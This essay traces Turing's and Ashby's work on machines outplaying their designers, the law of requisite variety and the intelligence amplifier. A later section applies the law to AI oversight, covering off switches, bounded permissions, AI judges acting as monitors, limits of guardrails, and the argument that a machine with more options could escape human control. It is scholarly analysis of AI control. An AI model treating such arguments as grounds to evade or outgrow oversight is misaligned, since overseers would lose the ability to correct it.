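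Turing most likely meant what he said about machines rivalling people, since he argued for it repeatedly and at length. He probably also believed that machines could surpass people, because he denied that any human ability was out of their reach and gave reasons why they would keep improving. It is harder to judge whether he expected them to take over. He mentioned this in a single sentence, on an assumption he had made for the sake of argument, and cited a satirical novel in support. He evidently enjoyed alarming his listeners with the idea, but he did not tell them it was impossible. In his May talk he remarked that speakers usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming something a machine could never do, and said that he could offer none.

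## Can a machine outplay its designer? The dispute of 1950 to 1953

Turing expected machines to surpass people, and his child machine was a plan for getting there. Ashby tried to give something closer to a proof of the narrowest of the four claims, that a machine can beat its designer at a task. He had asserted this about chess in 1948. In 1952 he argued for it twice, in a fourteen-page paper for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", and in a talk at the ninth Macy conference in March, which fills four pages of the published proceedings. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists both.

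### Chess computers in 1950

Chess was an obvious test because people had long treated skill at it as a sign of intelligence. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo with building the first real chess-playing machine in 1914. It could play only one ending, a king and rook against a lone king. In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play whole games. He thought a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

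In theory, a computer could play perfect chess by listing every possible game and working backwards from the endings. In practice there are far too many games. Ensmenger takes a typical master's game as 84 turns, with about 38 legal moves at each turn, which makes

38⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹³³

lines of play. If every atom in the universe had been a computer checking a million positions a second since the Big Bang, they would together have checked about 10⁹⁹. So a chess program has to look a few moves ahead and then judge the positions it reaches by rules of thumb, for example by counting a queen as worth nine pawns. Somebody has to choose those rules.

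In February 1950 Shannon wrote in *Scientific American*, which later reprinted the passage as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, that a chess computer "might well defeat the program designer". A computer that checks every reply never overlooks a threatened piece, while a tired programmer often does. Shannon thought the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He added that a designer who was annoyed enough at losing could easily change the program to make it play worse, so he was not suggesting that a designer who lost to the machine would lose control of it.

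Others expected less of chess machines. Eliot Slater, the psychiatrist in the Ratio Club, wrote a paper on statistics for a chess computer that dealt with mobility, the number of moves open to a player. In the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* in 1950, F. L. Stumpers said that he had discussed Shannon's design with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, and that both doubted the machine would play better than an average club player. Shannon could still have been right that a machine can outplay its designer, since many programmers play worse than that. Stumpers also warned against giving mobility too much weight, which is the kind of mistake that worried Ashby, where the designer's error is built into the machine.

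### Gold's single bit

Ashby had been wondering since at least the spring of 1950 how much a designer has to put into a machine. Husbands and Holland found in his journal a record of a conversation with Gold and Pringle at a club meeting about how much information it takes to specify a particular machine and, by extension, how much an animal's genes must contain. Ashby seems to have assumed that a complicated animal needs a correspondingly large amount of information.

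Gold disagreed. He said that "the most complicated organisation can be produced as a result of a single bit" if the machinery for producing it already exists. Husbands and Holland think this refuted Ashby's argument, and they credit Gold with seeing decades early how much depends on the way an organism develops from its genes.

The proviso about machinery matters because one press of a button can start a printing press that turns out an encyclopaedia, but only after someone has written the encyclopaedia and set the type. A short computer program that prints a million digits of π is a better example for Gold, because the machinery is also small and the programmer doesn't need to know more than the first few digits.

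For chess, Gold's remark means that a designer can get a complete strategy out of a machine without putting one in. But a single bit can only decide between two results. If the machinery can produce 1,024 chess-players and only one plays well, picking that one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the designer is too weak a player to supply those ten bits, they have to come from somewhere else.

### Ashby's argument

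Ashby used the word "outplay" in a narrow sense. A machine that looks six moves ahead will probably beat a designer who looks only three ahead, but this is no more surprising than a crane lifting more than the engineer who built it. Ashby excluded such victories by supposing that the machine could calculate no further ahead than its designer, so that it could win only by judging positions better. Whether it could do so was a harder question than the one Shannon had answered in passing.

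The natural way to give a machine judgement is to write down rules, but a mediocre chess player's rules can exclude the best moves because he cannot tell them from blunders. Suppose he tells the machine never to give up its queen for a lesser piece. This is usually good advice, but some of the finest wins in chess begin with a queen sacrifice, and this machine will never make one, however many games it plays. Ashby was already worrying about this in 1951. ashby.info's *Chess*, which reproduces his index to the journal entries on the game, lists notes on "super" moves and a summary that eliminating wrong moves "may eliminate too much".

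Ashby's remedy was to generate the rules at random, for example with a Geiger counter beside a speck of radium. Most of these rules will be far worse than the designer's, but the random source can also produce better ones because it is not limited by the designer's beliefs about chess, such as how to use the queen. The machine then plays games with each rule, drops the rules that lose and keeps the ones that win. The designer has to supply the rules of chess, the random source and the instruction to keep whatever wins, but does not have to recognise a good move.

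Suppose, for example, that a rule for judging chess positions consists of ten yes-or-no settings, one of which is whether the machine may ever give up its queen for pieces of lower value. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, and we assume that exactly one of them is good enough to outplay the designer.

1. The designer fixes the queen setting at "no", which happens to be wrong, and lets the machine experiment with the other nine. The machine can now try 512 rules. The good one is not among them, so it will never find it.
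2. The designer leaves all ten settings to chance. Each draw now has one chance in 1,024 of producing the good rule, and the machine will probably find it if it keeps going long enough.

Ashby had in mind both biological evolution and more ordinary kinds. Around the time he was thinking about how to play "super chess", he noted that pastry-making and the staining of tissue for the microscope had both developed along Darwinian lines. A baker can vary a recipe and keep the version that tastes best without understanding the chemistry. Over several generations, bakers may arrive at a pastry that none of them could have designed.

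### Bigelow, Hick and Haldane on noise

Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener on predicting the paths of aircraft, objected at the Macy conference that random noise adds no information. Hick raised much the same objection in Britain. According to Husbands and Holland, Ashby's paper caused debate within the club, and Hick in particular denied that random processes, such as mutations in evolution, could be a source of information. He also argued the point in the journal. Hick had doubted Ashby's reliance on chance since 1947, and in November 1952 he gave the club a talk on designing randomizing devices.

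The word "information" caused some of the trouble. By Shannon's measure a random source is full of it, since every toss of a fair coin yields a bit. But those bits are not about chess. To see how much the machine has learned about chess, one has to ask how uncertain it still is about which rule is the good one:

information gained = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

In the example with 1,024 rules, the uncertainty changes as follows:

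| Stage | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| Before the machine draws a rule | 10 |
| After it draws a rule, but before it plays | 10 |
| After it plays and the rule fails | 9.9986 |
| After it plays and the rule succeeds | 0 |

Bigelow and Hick were right about the noise, because drawing a rule gives the machine no information. The machine gains information when it tests the rule. A failure eliminates one of 1,024 candidates and gives about a thousandth of a bit, while a success gives all ten bits. Because failure is almost certain, the average gain is only about 0.011 bits per test.

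So the objection corrects Ashby's explanation but doesn't refute his conclusion. The noise generates candidates, and the information about which candidate is good comes from the results of play. Similarly, a mutation for thicker fur contains no information about the climate, but the animal's survival through a hard winter does.

In Ashby's scheme the ten bits come from the games, which can be played without the designer present. A critic could still argue that the designer supplied the information indirectly by telling the machine to keep what wins. But a designer can define success without knowing how to achieve it, just as a shipping company can offer a prize for the fastest Atlantic crossing without knowing how to build the ship.

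The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joined the dispute with a three-page note, "The Mechanical Chess Player", in the journal's next issue. He had helped to create the mathematical theory of natural selection, and had hosted Wiener for much of his 1947 visit to England. The dispute mattered to biology too, because if selection among random changes could not produce anything beyond what went into it, the theory of natural selection would have been in doubt.

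### Wiesner on systematic search

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued at the Macy conference that a machine could do as well by going through the possibilities systematically, without a random source.

The numbers in the example support a stronger claim than he made. A machine that draws rules at random, with repeats allowed, needs 1,024 tries on average to find the good rule, and has a 37% chance of not having found it after that many. A machine that tries the rules in order needs about 512 tries on average and never more than 1,024. The random searcher needs about twice as many on average because it keeps no record of its failures, and so loses the small amount of information each one provides.

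A systematic search also leaves nothing out, which was the whole purpose of the Geiger counter. Ashby therefore needed only a wider set of candidates than the designer's own taste would supply, and random noise is one way to get it. Random search does have the practical advantages that Turing pointed out in 1950. For example, if every rule that begins with "no" is hopeless, a systematic machine that tries those first will fail 512 times in a row.

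Ashby continued to think about when a search could do better than chance. He wrote in his 1953 journal that the brain can profit if its environment offers "constraint", but can otherwise do no better than search at random. Constraint here means regularity, so that what happens in one case is a guide to others. The second claim is less important and slightly too strong, since a searcher that remembers its failures can at least avoid repeating them.

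If each of the ten settings makes the machine a little stronger when it is right, whatever the other nine are, the machine can test a starting rule, then change the settings one at a time and keep each change that improves its results. This takes eleven tests, compared with about 512 for Wiesner's search and 1,024 for Ashby's. In 1961 Ashby noted that knowing the intermediate goals in a search can cut the time "fabulously", according to ashby.info.

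### How many games would it take?

The example so far assumes that the machine can tell a good rule from a bad one at once. In real chess, one game is not enough to tell them apart, because a poor rule sometimes wins and a good one sometimes loses. Suppose that the good rule beats the designer in 60% of games and each of the others in 50%, ignoring draws. If the machine plays 100 games with every rule, the good one will win about 60, but about 29 of the other 1,023 will also win 60 or more by luck.

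Playing more games solves this problem. If each rule plays 1,000 games and needs 560 wins to pass, the good rule will almost certainly pass and probably none of the others will. Even the systematic search then needs about half a million games on average, which would take nearly a year at one game a minute. A human designer could hardly play that many games, so the machine would have to play another machine or a copy of the designer's program.

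The search becomes impractical when the rules have more settings. Ten yes-or-no settings are very few for a game as complicated as chess. With a hundred there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁰. A machine that tested a million rules a second, in order, would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ years on average to find a single good one, which is more than a million times the age of the universe. Ashby's argument shows that a machine could outplay its designer, but not that anyone could build one that would do so in a reasonable time. This gap seems a more serious problem than any that Bigelow or Hick raised about noise.

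Ashby saw at least part of the problem. A defeat shows that something went wrong, but not which of the machine's forty or so moves was to blame, and discarding the whole rule also loses whatever was good in it. The homeostat had the same fault, since it had to give up an old adaptation to make a new one. In 1952 Ashby's chess notes included entries on "selective correction" and "discriminative feedback", by which he presumably meant feedback that changes only the part at fault.

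Turing reached a similar conclusion in a chapter on chess that he published in 1953. It described a program that he had to carry out by hand because, as Ensmenger notes, no existing machine could run it. Turing called the program a caricature of his own play and admitted that it made the same sort of oversights as he did. Still, he doubted the common view that nobody can program a machine to play better than he plays himself. He compared it to the statement that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. Both were false as far as he knew, and he thought people accepted them because they sounded as though there ought to be a neat proof.

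In the same chapter, Turing suggested that a machine could try variations in its method of play, such as different values for the pieces, and adopt whichever worked best. This is close to Ashby's scheme, but it starts from a reasonable set of rules. Such a search can succeed much sooner if small changes in the values make small differences to the play. It also carries more of the designer's prejudices, since a program that only adjusts the value of a queen will never add a consideration that Turing had not thought of. Ashby's player avoids those prejudices but has to search a far larger set of possibilities.

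### Machines that outplayed their makers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, settled the first claim in practice with the simpler game of checkers, or draughts. His program judged positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and adjusted the weights as it played. In 1959 Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had written its program. He had drawn up the list of features himself, so his program relied more on its designer's ideas than Ashby's random player would have, but it found better weights than he could have given it.

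Chess took much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it could certainly have beaten the engineers who built it. But it relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions, and Ashby had excluded victories of that sort. Ensmenger argues that these brute-force methods made computers much better at chess but distracted researchers from more fruitful work on artificial intelligence.

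AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind announced in 2017, comes much closer to what Ashby had in mind. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no advice about strategy. It began by playing at random against itself, learned from the results, and within hours was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. It examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so it won largely through better judgement. The designers also added random noise to its choice of moves during training, so that it would sometimes try a move it would otherwise have dismissed. AlphaZero improved by changing millions of internal numbers a little at a time, using both the results of its games and what it found by looking ahead, rather than by drawing complete strategies at random and throwing out the losers. It could improve this way because chess has a lot of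 what Ashby called constraint, and a lesson from one position often applies to many others.

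## The law of requisite variety, 1956

The dispute about chess concerned how much a designer has to put into a machine. Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, concerns a related quantity, the number of different things a regulator must be able to do. Ashby (1956) stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows. The book was written mainly for biologists as a textbook, with exercises and no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. People now cite the law in arguments about whether humans can control AI, often without stating the conditions its proof requires.

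Variety is the number of distinct states a thing can take. A British traffic light has three lamps, which could show 2³ = 8 combinations of lit and unlit. In normal use it shows only four (red, red with amber, green, and amber), so its variety is four, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ashby called this kind of reduction a constraint. The count also depends on the purpose, so a pedestrian who cares only whether the cars have to stop might count two states.

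### Nine temperatures and three settings

Ashby derived the law from a game played on a table by two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D chooses a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. R tries to allow as few different outcomes as possible.

Heating a room is an example. Suppose the temperature outside can be any whole number of degrees from 10 to 18, which makes nine disturbances. The heater has three settings: off, low (which adds three degrees) and high (which adds six). The walls provide no insulation, so with the heater off, the room is at the outside temperature. Each cell gives the room temperature, and bold marks the best setting.

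| Outside | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | **16** |
| 11 | 11 | 14 | **17** |
| 12 | 12 | 15 | **18** |
| 13 | 13 | **16** | 19 |
| 14 | 14 | **17** | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | **18** | 21 |
| 16 | **16** | 19 | 22 |
| 17 | **17** | 20 | 23 |
| 18 | **18** | 21 | 24 |

This strategy keeps the room at 16, 17 or 18 degrees. No strategy can leave fewer than three temperatures, because no outcome appears twice in the same column:

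1. R picks a cell in the first row, say the 16 under "high".
2. To get 16 again in another row, R has to use another column, since each column contains 16 only once.
3. After three rows R has used every column, so a fourth row must bring in a new outcome.

Each outcome can therefore cover at most three of the nine rows, and R needs at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

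To hold the room at a single temperature, the heater would need nine settings.

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which R cannot always reach. Ashby printed a nine-by-three table of letters in which the best strategy leaves five outcomes, although the minimum is three. The law also does not determine which outcomes remain. A heater whose settings added 0, 1 and 2 degrees could also limit the room to three temperatures, but they would be 12, 15 and 18 degrees.

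Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the possible arrangements of a table, so no new circuit could overturn it, just as no invention could arrange three objects as the corners of a square. However, anyone who applies the law to a real case has to show that the table fits the case, and they may be wrong about that.

### Logarithms, entropy and Shannon's theorem

Measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

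V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the room, log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Ashby's slogan for this was "variety can destroy variety".

Counting states is too crude when some disturbances are much more common than others, so Ashby also proved the law for Shannon's measure of information, H, often called entropy. Let E be the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance. The rule against repeats becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that under any fixed response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof has three steps:

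1. One can write the joint uncertainty about D and R in two ways: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. Replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) cannot make the right-hand side smaller, so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The new right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about R and E, which is never more than H(R) + H(E).

Subtracting H(R) gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The middle term, H(R|D), raises the minimum variety of the outcomes when the regulator acts at random. Suppose someone sets the heater by rolling a die and never looks outside. The responses still have 1.585 bits of variety, but H(R|D) is also 1.585 bits, so the terms cancel and the room varies at least as much as the weather. Bigelow and Hick had made a similar point about noise in the chess dispute. Variety helps a regulator only if its responses depend on the disturbances. If they depend only on the disturbances, the middle term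 is zero and the formula has the same form as the logarithmic one.

Shannon had already proved a very similar result about communication, his Theorem 10, which states that a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as the channel can carry information. For example, if a line carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong, the receiver is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty per symbol, and the correction channel needs at least that capacity. Ashby compared the noise to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. In his case the message has zero entropy, because the regulator's function is to keep the outcome constant.

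One of Ashby's exercises shows how demanding the law can be. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter, a total of 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. Both figures are far below the divisions' combined ten million, so he cannot regulate completely against everything the enemy might do. Most of those movements probably wouldn't matter to a real general.

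### When the simple formula fails

The general's reply is a fair one, because the simple formula assumes that every disturbance needs its own response. Ashby gave a corrected version for cases where this is false. If each outcome appears k times in every column, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

Suppose thick walls even out small differences, so that 10, 11 and 12 degrees outside all affect the room as 11 would, and the higher temperatures group in threes the same way. Now k = 3, and the three settings can always hold the room at 17 degrees. Ashby's examples of passive protection include the tortoise's shell and the seal's blubber. He contrasted them with a fencer without armour, who has to parry every thrust.

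A regulator also needs less variety when several outcomes are acceptable. Three settings give complete regulation for anyone who is comfortable between 16 and 18 degrees. In another exercise, Ashby imagines a butler expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry, but gin and sherry are enough to please whoever comes. Somebody has to decide in advance what is acceptable, and the book takes that decision as given.

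Poor information has the opposite effect, because a regulator cannot respond to differences it does not detect. If the outside thermometer can only distinguish "cold" from "mild", three heater settings are no better than two. Under the law, the minimum number of room temperatures is then five (9/2, rounded up), and this heater can't get below six. Spare levers would not help the railway signalman Ashby mentions, who knows that fog has arrived but not where all his trains are.

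The regulator's timing also matters. In the game, R moves before the outcome is fixed, like a mouse that reaches its hole ahead of the cat. The thermostat of a water bath cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in, and reacts only when the water starts to cool. It gets its information from the errors it is meant to prevent, so the better it works, the less information it gets. Ashby concluded that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect. It offers no protection against a disturbance whose first error is fatal, but it can still be very useful if small errors come before large ones. In the water bath, a drop of half a degree can trigger the heating that prevents a drop of ten.

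### Controlling a machine that has more options

Suppose a machine can take 1,000 actions and its operators have ten possible responses. If each action counts as a disturbance, and different actions always produce different outcomes under the same response, at least 100 outcomes remain possible, and the operators cannot hold the machine to the one they want. On this simple reading, arithmetic alone proves the fourth claim, that a machine can escape human control, for any machine with enough options.

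Ashby came close to this reading when he discussed dictators. People often said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but Ashby wrote that, according to the law, his control amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this statement, and that its chief virtue for the moment was its exactness. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a dictator rules through police and officials. If they obey him, they belong to the regulator, which is then much larger than one man. The law cannot settle whether they do, or whether they disobey him and are among the disturbances.

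Ashby also warned ecologists, economists and psychotherapists that they might achieve only a fraction of what they wanted, because the systems they dealt with had so much more variety than they did. But he seems not to have applied the law to people facing a machine that has more options than they do. The machines in his examples usually regulate something on people's behalf. When a regulator's capacity is too small, he suggested lowering the standard, increasing the capacity, or finding a constraint that makes the disturbances less varied than they look. Someone who has to control a machine can use versions of all three.

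People can create a constraint by restricting what the machine can do. A company might let a program pay only twenty approved suppliers, and only up to a fixed sum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions, automated checks and separate authorization for actions with serious consequences, so that people don't have to review every action. However, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that enforcing alignment between a system and its parts usually leaves the parts with fewer ways to respond to trouble. If all twenty suppliers run out, for example, the program cannot buy from another. Its owners would then have a reason to loosen the limit, especially if their competitors already had.

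Operators can also ignore most of what a machine does and regulate only the outcomes that matter. An off switch is an extreme case. Every cell in its column of the table reads "stopped", so the rule against repeats fails completely and one response covers any number of actions. The machine's variety makes no difference as long as the switch works, someone uses it in time, and stopping is acceptable. Any of these conditions can fail, as in Ashby's 1948 story of the planning machine whose power switches people locked on.

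People also do not need a response to everything a machine could do if it reliably does only a few things. A chess program may have thirty legal moves in a position and always choose the same one. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. They introduce this distinction for the controlling system, but it is just as useful for the machine being controlled. However, it is hard to know that the machine will keep behaving as it has so far.

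Ashby wrote most about the remaining option, using other machines as regulators. Twenty men may be unable to keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners that do it for them. The conditioners sense the air directly, so information about it doesn't have to pass through the men. Ashby wrote that when one regulator builds another, the capacity of the second "is not bounded by that of" the first. He developed this idea into the intelligence amplifier at the end of the book.

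The same book describes a controller who only sets the target and leaves a regulator to achieve it. If the regulator can reach any of three targets whatever the disturbance, the controller fully controls the outcome by choosing among three orders. So a person could direct a machine with far more variety than he has. But Ashby assumes that the regulator must obey. Most of the disagreement about controlling advanced AI concerns that assumption, and the law does not help decide whether it holds. Having one AI system watch another does not remove the problem, because people would still need a way to tell when the watcher had failed.

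### Does a regulator need a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a further theorem, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System". The proof establishes less than the title, which taken literally would mean that nobody can control an AI system well without a model of it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states more exactly that, among the regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, the simplest must be homomorphic images of the system. A homomorphic image is a simplified copy that may merge several states into one but preserves the relations between them. The heater's rule is a model in this weak sense, since it merges nine temperatures into three settings.

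The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings and doubts that the theorem is immediately useful for neural networks. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a different version. In this version, every good regulator has a model in the sense that an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with what happens, but the model can be trivial.

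A detailed model would still be valuable to anyone who wanted to do more than switch a machine off, but it may be hard to get. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield notes that phenomena such as chaos make complex systems inherently difficult to predict and design.

### The law in papers on AI oversight

Several papers of 2026 apply the law to AI, with different degrees of caution. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) presents it as a theorem for the design of AI agents, gives Ashby's logarithmic inequality, and concludes that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralize all disturbances. This conclusion holds only if different disturbances need different responses, since an off switch or a thick wall can neutralize many disturbances with very few states.

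Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. They add that a system needs variety in time as well as in strength. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard will still fail if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. They support these claims with definitions and examples that make the condition plausible, but they do not measure the variety of any AI system or its regulator.

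The yearly thermostat resembles an occasional audit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of AI agents that choose their own paths, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper accurately calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A proof would have to specify the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and show that the agents' behaviour varies between audits in ways that matter.

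*The CASE Framework* (2026) repeats the argument about audits and makes the bolder claim that the application of cybernetics to the oversight of agents is "now direct". It also draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who proposed ways to filter the variety that reaches managers and to amplify their own. One is an alarm that bypasses the hierarchy to reach the person responsible. If such measures work, the law shows that people need help with oversight but does not show that they must fail at it.

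Experiments can test whether the law is useful in practice, though not the theorem itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. When a judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, the feedback loop scored −0.120. The score rose to +0.042 when the judge saw 63% of them, but only to +0.048 when it saw them all. This supports Ashby's point about poor information, though most of the gain came well before the information was complete.

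The experiments also varied how the judge could report. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the scores the judges gave carried 1.56 bits. Free text and more structured reports could carry more information. The law limits what a judge can achieve with a given channel, but in these experiments the formats ranked by the accuracy of the reports, not the number of bits.

Other limits on AI oversight have been proved, but using a different branch of mathematics. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives limits on filters for language model outputs from results that include Rice's theorem. Roughly, this theorem states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A regulator with too few responses to satisfy Ashby's law can in principle acquire more, but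 extra responses do not make an undecidable question decidable. People can sometimes avoid the question by allowing only outputs simple enough to check.

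## The intelligence amplifier, 1956

If one regulator can build another with a greater capacity than its own, people might be able to build a machine that solves problems too hard for them. Ashby called such a machine an intelligence amplifier. He proposed it in 1956, briefly in the last pages of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and at greater length in a chapter of *Automata Studies*, a collection that Shannon edited with the American mathematician John McCarthy. The title of Asaro's *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers* (2008) suggests that the proposal grew out of Ashby's earlier work on adaptation. The proposal reuses the homeostat's method of trying one setting after another until it finds a stable one.

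### Problem-solving as selection

Ashby argued that solving a problem means picking the right item from a set of possibilities. The answer to a puzzle about the apples in John's sack is one number out of all possible numbers, and the solution to a crossword is one arrangement of letters out of all those that would fill the grid. He found it hard to think of any problem, playful or serious, that could not be reduced to this kind of selection.

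Ashby thought that intelligence tests also measured the ability to select. One test shows a child a common object and asks its name, so the child has to pick one word out of all words. Another asks how the child would find a ball in a field, and only a few of the possible paths will do.

In the book he wrote only that it was "not impossible" that intellectual power was equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". He was more definite in a 1961 paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, where he called goal-seeking processes that show a high power of selection the intelligent processes par excellence. He thought processes peculiar to the living brain were neither intelligent nor stupid. This definition applies equally to people and machines, and it allows intelligence to be measured in bits.

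### Where the extra selection comes from

The total selection made in stages can never exceed the sum of the stages. Ashby's example is a pack of 52 cards, where finding one card takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Someone who makes a selection of two bits and then one of three bits still needs at least 0.7 bits more. This limit applies to every machine, so an intelligence amplifier needs a source for its extra selection.

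Ashby compared the intelligence amplifier to a crane. The driver's arm only moves the control handle, and coal or oil powers the lifting. An engineer who designs cranes can therefore say that they amplify nothing. Ashby joked that the simplest amplifier is a boy whose father does the heavy lifting. He thought the engineer was right, but so was a dock manager with a ship to load, who cares only that a small movement of a handle raises a locomotive.

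Ashby gave the example of a water bath whose owner has to correct its temperature 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets 36,500 bits of correct choices in a year from those 1,000, an amplification of about 36. The rest of the selection comes from the water, because its temperature determines each correction.

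In a more extreme case, a man whose electrical supply fluctuates hundreds of times a second picks a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing among three items is a selection of about 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then makes far more corrections than he could. Ashby expected some readers to dismiss the example because the manufacturer had done the designing, but he replied that the man depended on the manufacturer no more blatantly than the crane driver depended on fuel.

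The reply is fair, but the arithmetic measures saved labour more than intelligence. Over ten years the same thermostat would have an amplification of 365 but be no cleverer than in its first year. Its owner could have made every correction by hand. Ashby needed a different kind of example to show that a machine can solve a problem its maker cannot.

He found one in biology. An animal's genes can hold only a limited amount of information. He argued that in mammals they specify some basic regulators in the brain, and from birth these shape the cortex through experience. The adult brain is a better regulator than the genes could have specified in detail, because the environment supplies much of the design. "Let no one say that it cannot be done," Ashby wrote of amplifying intelligence, since genes do it whenever they form a brain. This shows that a process can produce something more capable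 than itself. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce such genes, and Ashby had to explain how an engineer could do it faster.

### How the machine would work

Ashby based his design on an idea from his *Automata Studies* chapter, quoted in TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*: "Any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers." Such a sequence will also contain vastly more wrong answers, so the machine's main job is to reject them.

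To illustrate the design, suppose that someone who can multiply but knows no method for finding factors wants a pair of two-digit numbers whose product is 8,633.

1. The user states what counts as a solution: the two numbers must multiply to 8,633.
2. A random source draws two numbers between 10 and 99, say 41 and 76.
3. The machine multiplies them and gets 3,116. This fails the test, so a relay closes and the source draws again.
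4. The draws continue until the source happens to produce 89 and 97. The product is right, the relay stays open and the machine stops.

There are 8,100 possible pairs, and two of them are correct (89 and 97 in either order), so the machine needs 4,050 draws on average. It makes a selection of about 12 bits without the user having to know how to find factors.

The relay does the same job as the relays in the homeostat. Ashby described this as one part of a system vetoing the states of another, and imagined the vetoing part saying "no good, still no good" until it found a state to keep. As far as he could see, any machine built to select would have to work this way. No part of the machine needs to work towards the answer, because the machine can come to rest only there.

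Ashby used "random" to mean only that the source was unrelated to the problem. The digits of π are fixed, but they would probably serve as random numbers in an agricultural experiment. Yesterday's price of a gold share would do for a study of a rat in a maze, though not for a study of the financial system.

Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes the same arrangement as two systems, one that generates alternatives and one that selects among them by a criterion set from outside. Information circulates between the two until an alternative meets the criterion. Humans contribute intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine, and the designer does not need to know every alternative.

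In the example, the user selects the goal, and the designer selects the parts, the wiring and the range of numbers. The machine selects the answer. As in the chess example, a designer who narrows the range too much can exclude the answer.

### A thousand wheels

A machine can make four thousand draws very quickly, but most interesting problems have far more possibilities. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms, and jokingly called this selection a "mega-pick". A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need about 10⁵⁹ years. But if someone could say at each step which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, the search would take only 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second.

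Halving works only if somebody can say which half of the possibilities contains the solution, and a person with an unsolved problem usually can't. Ashby had a more practical way to save time, which he had explained in *Design for a Brain* using the example of a row of wheels. He compared three ways of bringing every wheel to a successful position. Suppose there are 1,000 wheels, each spin takes one second, and each wheel has an even chance of success at every spin.

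| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Spin all the wheels together, and start again unless all succeed at once | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 10²⁹³ years |
| Spin one wheel until it succeeds, leave it there and go on to the next | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Spin all the wheels together, but keep each success and spin only the failures again | About 11 seconds |

The first method is hopeless because the chance that all 1,000 wheels succeed on the same spin is (½)¹⁰⁰⁰. In the second, each wheel needs two spins on average. In the third, about 500 wheels succeed in the first second, 250 in the next and 125 in the one after that, so about one is left after ten seconds. The chance that all the wheels have succeeded after n seconds is

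(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

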